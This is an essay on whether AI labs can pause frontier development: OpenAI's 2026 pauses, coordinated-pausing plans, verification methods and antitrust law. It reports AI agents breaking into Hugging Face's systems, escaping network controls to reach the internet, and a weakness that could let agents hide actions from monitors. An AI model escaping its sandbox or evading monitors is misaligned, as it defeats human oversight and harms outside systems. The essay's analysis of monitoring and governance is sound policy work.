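On the night of 12 September, hours after the labs' leaders had endorsed pacing, the former Trump official David Sacks wrote that unless OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without waiting for the government, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture here means an industry getting rules written for its own benefit.

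The dare is not entirely fair, because Sacks had spent the same day promoting the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. A lab that accepted the dare would have done what he said was dangerous, and a lab that declined would have confirmed his suspicion. A lab can also sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reason not to go first, as in the assurance game. But Sacks had a point about the importance of giving something up. The labs' leaders had mostly offered words on 12 September, and slowing down alone would have been much better evidence of sincerity.

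Within three days Altman appeared to reply, though it isn't clear that he had Sacks in mind. He wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). ABC News reports that he also said the company needed neither legislation nor an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. He did not commit OpenAI to a specific pace. He had already told staff that he hoped rivals would follow if OpenAI slowed down (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*).

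Anthropic had committed itself to outside evaluators before Sacks wrote, but their presence doesn't slow the company down.

### The summer pause

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these measures on 18 August but did not date the two-week halt. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) puts it in July.

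OpenAI gave a second reason besides the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was then developing, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

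The two weeks were only part of the slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Much of the work on Astra was also on hold until it could move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. A lab can evidently keep studying a model while holding back the training that would make it stronger.

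OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no amount. The only number it gave was for its new monitoring system, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The system will keep using that computing power after the two weeks.

The company also isolated its research environments more strictly from the internet and from each other. For its stronger models, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools. If the monitors report a serious breach and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, staff are supposed to stop the work.

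### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. It announced this on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. The wider halt was somewhat shorter than the eleven days from the incident to the restart, because it began after the first run had stopped.

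OpenAI explained that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The first assumption was false, but the monitoring system did raise an alert within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the pause in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. This suggests that the monitoring OpenAI had expanded over the summer worked well, but an agent had still got out a month after the company described its stricter isolation.

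The halt covered only internal work. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers ran as usual, so the company kept most of its income. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but again it gave no figure. On 5 November, five weeks after training resumed, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

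OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. They found flaws the company hadn't known about, which OpenAI says it fixed before it restarted training without live internet access. The pause also did some good outside the company, because the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers have since released a fixed version (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

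Outsiders can't confirm all of this. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs.

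### Did anyone follow?

OpenAI paused twice, and no rival announced a matching pause either time. Anthropic came closest. If 北京商报's report is right, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze parts of its reinforcement learning set-up and paused non-essential training. But the newspaper presents these changes as a response to Anthropic's own accidents. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 security test runs over the summer and found three cases in which its models had escaped. It would probably have acted on those cases whatever OpenAI did.

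In his essay, Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in and the speed of progress as his reasons, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it. The essay appeared less than a month after OpenAI announced the summer pause, so the pause might also have encouraged him. OpenAI responded to the break-in by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic did not announce anything comparable.

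Governments didn't follow either. In the week OpenAI announced the September pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. Technology executives signed the White House accord of 29 September while OpenAI's training was still stopped, but the accord was voluntary.

This is only weak evidence that lone pauses don't spread. Both of OpenAI's pauses were short and had causes specific to OpenAI, so a rival could reasonably regard them as repairs to OpenAI's own systems. The September pause would have ended before another company's leaders had met to discuss matching it. A lab that wanted rivals to follow would have to stop for longer, say that they all faced the same danger, and invite them to join by a set date.

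The two pauses show that a large commercial lab can halt its most important work within days and start again without obvious harm to its business. A week or two was also long enough to find and fix real faults, though not all of them, since Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

A two-week pause is little evidence of what would happen in a pause of six months or a year. In a longer pause, customers might leave for better models, researchers might take jobs where they could train something new, and investors might refuse to pay for idle data centres. Two weeks is too short for any of this to happen. OpenAI also chose when to resume, after repairs it could carry out itself. A lab waiting for a solution to the general problem of controlling superhuman AI couldn't know when it would be able to restart.

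OpenAI itself seems to have decided that it wants other labs to join it. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They wanted developers to share these limits, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

### How long a lead is long enough?

Suppose a lab is some months ahead of its nearest rival and stops, while the rival continues at the same speed. The best AI in the world then stops improving until the lab resumes or the rival overtakes it. So the delay lasts as long as the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

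| Lead over nearest rival | Two-week pause | Six-month pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay; lab ends 2 weeks behind | No delay; lab ends 6 months behind | No delay; lab ends 2 years behind |
| 3 months | 2 weeks' delay; lab still ahead | 3 months' delay; lab ends 3 months behind | 3 months' delay; lab ends 21 months behind |
| 12 months | 2 weeks' delay; lab still ahead | 6 months' delay; lab still ahead | 12 months' delay; lab ends 12 months behind |

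Once a pause lasts longer than the lab's lead, each further month puts the lab another month behind its rival without delaying the frontier. A lab that wants only to hold back the frontier should therefore resume before its rival catches up. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay when it is clearly ahead follows this reasoning.

A pause may change how fast rivals move. If a lab pauses with a six-month lead and a rival speeds up by half because it has hired the lab's researchers, the rival catches up in four months. If the rival instead slows to half speed because it had relied on copying the leader's models, it needs a year. The leader can make copying harder by keeping its best model private during the pause, but it would lose the income from selling it.

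Faster research also means that a lab loses more progress in each week of a pause. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, according to Quartz. If research as a whole had sped up that much, a lab would lose as much progress in a two-week stop as it used to lose in eight weeks. The real speedup is probably smaller, because people are poor judges of their own output and some experiments take as long as before. But a lead of several calendar months may now be harder to regain once lost.

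A lab with no lead can still reduce the danger by stopping if the danger is an accident in its own systems. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%, and it falls to 34% if one lab stops and the others don't speed up. With only two labs, it would fall from 19% to 10%. OpenAI was in this position in July and September. Its own agents were escaping, so it could stop them whatever Google or DeepSeek did.

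A lab that fears superintelligence itself gets much less from stopping alone, because a rival's superintelligence would be as dangerous to it as its own. It can use its lead for safety work and hope that others join the pause before the lead is gone. A one-year lead would give it time to publish its evidence and negotiate, but with a three-week lead it would probably have to reach an agreement with its rivals before it stopped.

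## How would a joint pause start, be checked and end?

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026, and no rival matched it. The labs had never agreed on what the others should do if one of them stopped. The fullest plan for such an agreement is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, then researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. It sets out how a failed test at one lab could lead all of them to stop.

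### One failed test stops every lab

Their plan has five steps:

1. Labs or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons. A model fails if it turns out to be too good at these things.
2. The developer of a model that fails stops training it and does not release it. It does the same with similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and stops publishing related research.
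3. The other labs learn of the failure and stop work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, probably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. The labs resume once they have reached an agreed safety threshold.

OpenAI roughly took the second step in August, when it slowed its own work because of Astra's possible hacking ability. If the labs had adopted the whole plan and treated that as a failed test, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had to stop work on any similar models and restrict those already on sale. Those restrictions would have cost them far more than OpenAI's pauses cost OpenAI, since ChatGPT ran as usual throughout.

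A great deal of money would then depend on how "similar" is defined. Models can resemble each other in design, size, training data or computing power, and Alaga and Schuett left the choice of measure to later research. They also left open how dangerous a model must be to fail. They wanted a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that a dangerous model could pass.

Labs can't recall a model once they have published it for anyone to download, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participating labs not to release frontier models that way. To participate, a company like DeepSeek would have to change its whole approach.

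### Four ways to run it

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the plan, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other labs | Who checks that they stop | Who decides they can resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Labs, outsiders or both | Whoever publishes the result | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each lab for itself |
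| Contract between labs | An auditor | The lab whose model failed | The other labs | The labs together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They liked the voluntary version of the pause least, because labs whose models had passed would want to restart before the lab whose model had failed. Once one lab restarted, the others would have good reason to follow.

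A contract would bind labs more firmly, if competition law allowed it, but a lab could still break it and pay the penalty. If pausing would cost a lab $5 billion and the penalty were $1 billion, the lab would save $4 billion by breaking the contract. Alaga and Schuett suggested tying penalties to revenue, so that they grow with the company.

They wanted governments to eventually require pauses by law. Since that could take years, they thought a shared auditor was the best compromise between what would work and what labs might accept. An auditor has no model of its own to sell, and it can warn the other labs so that they don't have to talk to each other. But the labs would have to give one organisation the power to halt work worth billions of dollars.

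### Their own doubts

Alaga and Schuett admitted that no empirical evidence yet supported the benefits they expected. They also listed ways labs could abuse the plan. A lab might train its models to pass the tests while leaving them dangerous, so auditors would have to keep some test questions secret. A leading lab might fake a failed test to hold back its rivals, and a lagging lab might want a pause to catch up.

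Some safety work also makes models more capable. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. A lab could do this during a pause, describe it as safety research and gain an advantage over other labs. Alaga and Schuett suggested capping how much capability a model may gain from such work.

Their answer on China is less convincing now. They thought fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models, but several now build them. They also argued that American labs wouldn't pause for long enough to lose their lead. That still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but not for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

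It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. For example, the evaluation group METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and a lot of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a pause had depended on that threshold, the labs would have needed a rule for what to do when an auditor can say only that a model has plausibly crossed it.

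### What should set off a pause

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop if-then commitments in 2023, wrote a primer on them for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. In his main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A lab with such a model must make sure that determined users can't get this advice from it and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A lab that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, such a lab would probably have to pause when it saw warning signs that it was nearing the tripwire.

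An if-then commitment is therefore mainly a promise to have safeguards ready. A lab that prepares them in time never has to pause. The commitment also applies whatever rival labs do, and if one lab fails to have its safeguards ready, the others don't have to pause.

The definitive test of Karnofsky's tripwire would be to see whether novices could build the weapon with the model and some equipment, but nobody can responsibly run that test. Testers can have novices work with a harmless substitute instead, but this is slow and expensive. Most labs just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's models score well, but a good score doesn't show that a model has reached the tripwire. Karnofsky's solution is a buffer, so that the lab acts when tests suggest the capability is close. Under that rule, METR's "plausible" would probably be enough for the lab to act.

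An unconditional pause has a simpler trigger. Governments could ban any training run above a certain size, and nobody would have to interpret a test. But they would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years to hold back the same models. A conditional pause avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do. But the dangerous model already exists when the pause begins, so someone could steal it or it could escape.

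In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty that combines the two approaches. If a model's training computation exceeded a set amount, auditors would have to examine the model and its developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

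The threshold is disputed. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Some experts would revise it once a year and others every couple of months.

A public verdict against AGI could also trigger a pause, but it would not tell the labs what they had to fix.

In November, Amodei (2026) added another trigger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that developers can build AI safely, but adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise to pause alone, since it doesn't mention rivals. But the trigger is a change of mind inside Anthropic, which outsiders couldn't observe unless the company announced it.

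### When may the labs start again?

Under an if-then commitment, a lab can resume as soon as its safeguards are in place. This condition for resuming is the easiest to plan for because the lab knows what it has to build.

Alaga and Schuett suggested making a pause harder to end than to avoid, by using tougher and more varied tests. Suppose a model fails because it can complete 8 out of 10 hacking tasks, and the lab retrains it until it completes only 7. The retraining may have done little more than teach the model to do badly on one task. An auditor could instead require the model to complete no more than 3 out of 10 tasks that the lab has never seen.

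The conditional treaty would presumably let labs resume when the safety institutes found the risk acceptable. The evidence will often be unclear, so it matters who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. Luca Righetti wants researchers to design tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make bioweapons. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. If a trial of a paused model were inconclusive, the lab could resume under a rule that required the institutes to prove danger, but not under one that required the lab to prove safety.

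Tests alone may never be enough to end a pause of the second kind. The UK's AI Security Institute has said tests can't currently certify a system as safe, so a lab would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works internally.

The strictest condition for ending a pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI progress until development can continue without catastrophic risks, including human extinction. People could keep using today's safe AI during the halt. Nobody knows how long it would take to meet that condition, and some governments would probably lose patience first.

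A pause may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries while the world's computing power keeps growing. A country that cheats late in the pause has more computing power, so it can reach the frontier frozen by the pause sooner and leave the other less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but if it were right, the last five months of a two-year pause would be in doubt. Negotiators could make the pause sustainable for longer by limiting new chips as well as training.

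Restarting is also risky, because labs that stop only their large training runs can keep improving their methods. If better methods tripled the effectiveness of training each year, the first run after a two-year pause would be as effective as a pre-pause run with nine times the computing power. Alaga and Schuett warned that such a jump could catch regulators off guard. The labs could agree to restart in stages, with tests after each modest increase in capability.

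### What inspectors would have to find

An inspector would look for three kinds of forbidden work. A large training run is the easiest to find, because it needs thousands of specialised chips for months and a lot of electricity. Research by AI agents is harder to spot, because the agents can run on the same chips used to answer customers' questions. Progress in algorithms, the methods behind the models, may start as an idea in one researcher's head.

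Most published verification methods are for large training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must confirm both that the known chips are doing what their owners say and that nobody has a hidden stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a cheat could spread a training run over many small sites.

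Inspectors could then check the records. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its records show how it used 6.9 million of them, and inspectors confirm this by rerunning a sample of the work. That leaves 300,000 chip-hours unexplained. If a banned training run needs 5 million, the data centre can't have completed one that month, but it could in about 17 months if the same number went unexplained every month.

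The table shows what the main methods would catch and miss. It draws largely on work by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Large training runs on registered chips | Smuggled chips, small experiments, new ideas | Inspectors could start counting chips now; tamper-proof tracking needs more research |
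| Power meters | Data centres that are busier than their records show | Training disguised as ordinary work | Meters exist, but no reliable way to tell from them what AI chips are doing |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Training spread across many chips | Chips without the device | Still needs research and development |
| On-site inspection | Extra chips or altered equipment at known sites | Secret sites | Possible now, but no agreement lets inspectors in |
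| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know, including new algorithms | Secrets kept by a small, loyal group | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Well-hidden ones, and it is hard to prove a case to others | In use for other purposes |
| Embedded evaluators | All three kinds of work inside a lab that cooperates | Whatever the lab hides, and other labs | METR has worked inside Anthropic since October |

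Scher and Thiergart think training would be hard to tell from other work by power use alone if a government was trying to hide the training. It would help if inspectors could briefly see the code, because they could then learn how each kind of work shows up in power readings.

One of the more promising proposals is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. They could still send text to customers, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. This would suit a pause well, because the labs could keep their products running. It would do much less to stop AI agents from doing research, since they work mostly by reading and writing text and could run small experiments on a group of 128 chips.

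Baker and colleagues leave out smaller projects, partly to protect ordinary users and researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, addresses limits on research itself, which are harder to check. He lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants, reviews of training code and whistleblowers. Some aren't ready, and he warns that others may turn out to be undesirable. A government could easily abuse the power to search any researcher's laptop for a better algorithm.

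AI agents also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it. If agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. The agents leave records of what they do, but someone outside the company would need the right to read those records.

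### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators could read those records, and Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pacing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

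An evaluator who can talk to staff and follow decisions about training should notice if a lab that claims to have paused starts a large run. Chip accounting might miss a team of AI agents redesigning the next model, but the evaluator could ask what the agents were working on.

However, evaluators can't always tell outsiders what they have seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material.

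A rival deciding whether to stay paused would therefore have to trust METR. The rival mainly needs to know whether Anthropic has stopped, which makes this less of a problem, because METR could answer yes or no without revealing any of Anthropic's methods.

The bigger problem is whether METR is independent enough for others to believe it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit.

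METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that it will say unwelcome things. But a finding that Anthropic had broken a pause would be far more damaging, and the company would have a strong motive to end METR's access before it could publish. The terms of a joint pause should therefore define removing an evaluator as a violation.

Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are as yet no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. With that much money involved, rivals may doubt that Accenture would report a violation by Anthropic.

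A pause would also need evaluators at every major lab. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as the signatories of the voluntary White House accord, which includes a promise of outside audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes no pause for auditors to check, but if the labs agreed to one, some of the people needed to check it might already be in place.

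### How good do the checks need to be?

Checks can deter cheating without being perfect. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, each side gets 3 if both keep the pause. A side that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught, but 1 if the other side catches it and starts racing again. If the chance of getting caught is q, cheating yields 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q on average, which is less than 3 when q is more than one third. At a 20% chance of getting caught, cheating yields 3.4, which is more than keeping the pause does. At 50%, it yields only 2.5.

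Several weak methods can together provide a one-third chance of catching a cheat. If four methods each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods for this reason and identify six that are largely independent. But a government that can fool inspectors may also be able to falsify the power meter readings, which would make the true chance lower.

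Checks must be much better when there is more to gain from cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of catching it would have to be above 78%. A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent military dominance might value undetected cheating even more.

False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because a side that keeps its word may lose the pause anyway. If inspectors have a 10% chance of wrongly accusing an honest side and restarting the race, keeping to the pause is worth only 2.8. The chance of catching a real cheat then has to be above 40% to deter cheating.

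The others also have to catch the cheat in time. If a secret project takes six months, inspectors need only a 6.5% chance of finding it each month to have a one-in-three chance of finding it before it finishes. If it takes two months, they need about 18% a month. Gan's clock matters because growing computing power makes secret projects faster, so inspection has to improve as the pause goes on.

Checking takes money and exposes secrets, and both sides must still think the pause worthwhile. In Gan's model, two countries can cooperate as long as each loses no more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from cooperating. In the example above, a joint pause is worth 2 more than a race, so each side should accept checks that lower its payoff by up to 2.

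### Can anyone make a powerful state comply?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thinks that better checks would not solve the main problems with a pause. It argues that every government and every firm in the computer industry would need to take part. It doubts that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would trust one another enough to stop, or let foreigners inspect their most advanced technology. Even if inspectors could reliably catch a cheat, it argues, the other governments could not force a large, powerful state to comply.

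The group restated this after Anthropic's June essay, in which the company promised research into the systems a credible pause would need. The group had once tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It concluded from that attempt that people knew what to do but couldn't get rival states to commit to it.

The group is right that nobody could force the United States or China to stop, but the pause in the example above doesn't depend on force. Each side stays paused because it fears that if it cheated, its rivals would start racing again and it would lose out. Arms control between great powers has worked similarly. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Nobody could enforce the treaty, but it lasted three decades, until the United States left in 2019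 after concluding that Russia was cheating.

That precedent is less reassuring for AI because cheating could bring a much larger advantage than secretly building a few banned missiles did. A country that secretly built superintelligence might gain so much that the others could never catch up. The threat to resume is also weaker if the paused labs have lost the staff and chips they would need. Labs that kept their research teams together and their data centres running could resume more easily, and that stronger threat would make the pause more likely to last.

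A pause probably doesn't need every government either, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few countries have. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate the chips further, so fewer governments have to agree. The United States and China could start a pause between themselves and deny chips to countries that refused to join. But the existing controls also target China. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks China's cooperation on safety, and the Chinese government may not cooperate while they remain.

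The Internet Governance Project also warns that a working pause would mean surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Baker and colleagues share some of this concern. They want checks to cover only very large uses of computing power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These limits would protect most people but leave small research projects unchecked, including some that could lead to better algorithms.

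Rival governments may become more willing to cooperate after a disaster. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. If an AI accident had the same effect, negotiators would have to use whatever verification methods were ready, and many of the technical ones still need years of work. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its talks with China on AI to start preparing verification measures.

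Amodei's condition is that democracies must be able to check what authoritarian governments agree to, which suggests starting with small agreements. He has praised the White House's steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. A hotline needs no inspectors, because neither side gives anything up. A limit on the size of training runs would require tracking chips, and a ban on research into better algorithms would require access to people and code that neither government is likely to grant soon.

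In November, Amodei also proposed that American law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These would be less drastic than a pause, but they might be harder to check, because inspectors would have to measure how fast a lab's AI is improving rather than just find out whether the lab is training a new model. METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that, even with access to the company's private data, much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

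## Would competition law allow a joint pause?

A joint pause could be illegal in the United States even if inspectors confirmed that every lab was complying. The labs would be competitors agreeing to hold back their products, and one of the main purposes of American competition law (antitrust) is to prevent such agreements.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides on its own to stop training doesn't violate it.

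When competitors agree on something, courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which means weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety in 2025, and an agreement like that would probably pass this test. But a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. If three cement makers agree to close a kiln each, they can't defend themselves by proving that the air is cleaner.

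Antitrust law protects competition to improve products, so a joint pause could be illegal even though the labs would keep selling their existing models and could argue that they hadn't limited output. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog, and they settled the case. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that an agreement to pause would be illegal per se if a court classed it as a restriction on output.

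The labs' best hope of avoiding that rule may be that a pause is so unusual. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes decline to apply it when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when rivals must agree on some limits to have a product at all. The Supreme Court declined for the second reason in a 1984 case about college football, since teams can't play without shared rules, but it still struck down the colleges' limits on televised games.

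Losing an antitrust case would be expensive for the labs. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue, and customers can claim three times their losses. For example, if a six-month pause made an AI subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 50 million subscribers, they would lose $600 million, and the labs could owe them $1.8 billion.

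### The more binding the pause, the greater the risk

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead compares versions of Alaga and Schuett's plan, in which the other labs also pause if one fails a test.

He sees little risk if each lab decides for itself, even under public pressure. Companies may watch one another and act alike as long as they haven't agreed to, so a lab could stop because it saw a rival stop. Anthropic's promise to match the protections of careful rivals is probably safe too, because Anthropic would be responding to what those rivals do without asking them for anything.

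A contract between the labs carries the most risk, because they would be promising each other to restrict supply. Felstead thinks the labs could more easily defend an arrangement in which each signs only with a shared auditor. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. That happened to Toys "R" Us, which persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The toy makers accepted on condition that their competitors did the same, and in 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that they had in effect agreed with each other.

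To trust each other during a pause, the labs need firm commitments, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these same features establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. With a signed pledge and a start date, no lab would have to pause first, but a plaintiff would have the names, the terms and the date in writing.

The FTC can act against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how a price war with its only rival could end. Favaro and Clark's statement that Anthropic would expect to pause if others did is a little like that, but much vaguer.

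OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting it raises a similar problem. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help. The two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

### Would a court accept safety as a defence?

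Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineers' work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so judges couldn't exempt an industry on the grounds that competition there was too dangerous.

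The labs would make almost the same argument for a joint pause, that racing makes them careless and puts the public at risk. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer. The two cases therefore differ mainly in the scale of the harm, and it is unclear whether that would be enough to persuade a court.

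The labs might do better to stress how little competition they were giving up. The engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complicated. If a pause began with a failed test, covered only similar models and ended when the fault was fixed, the labs would still compete on everything else. They could also argue that customers want AI that doesn't escape, so time for repairs makes the product better. These arguments might justify a joint stop of two weeks, but they would be a poor defence of a pause meant to keep AGI off the market for years.

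### Amodei, Altman and a lawsuit

According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote in his September essay that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or legislation.

Both views can be right. OpenAI needs no waiver to slow its own development or let evaluators in. But Amodei also wants labs to agree on how fast they may develop AI, and a limit that competitors set together is much closer to a restriction on output.

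On 18 September, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers would get less for their money, and they want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

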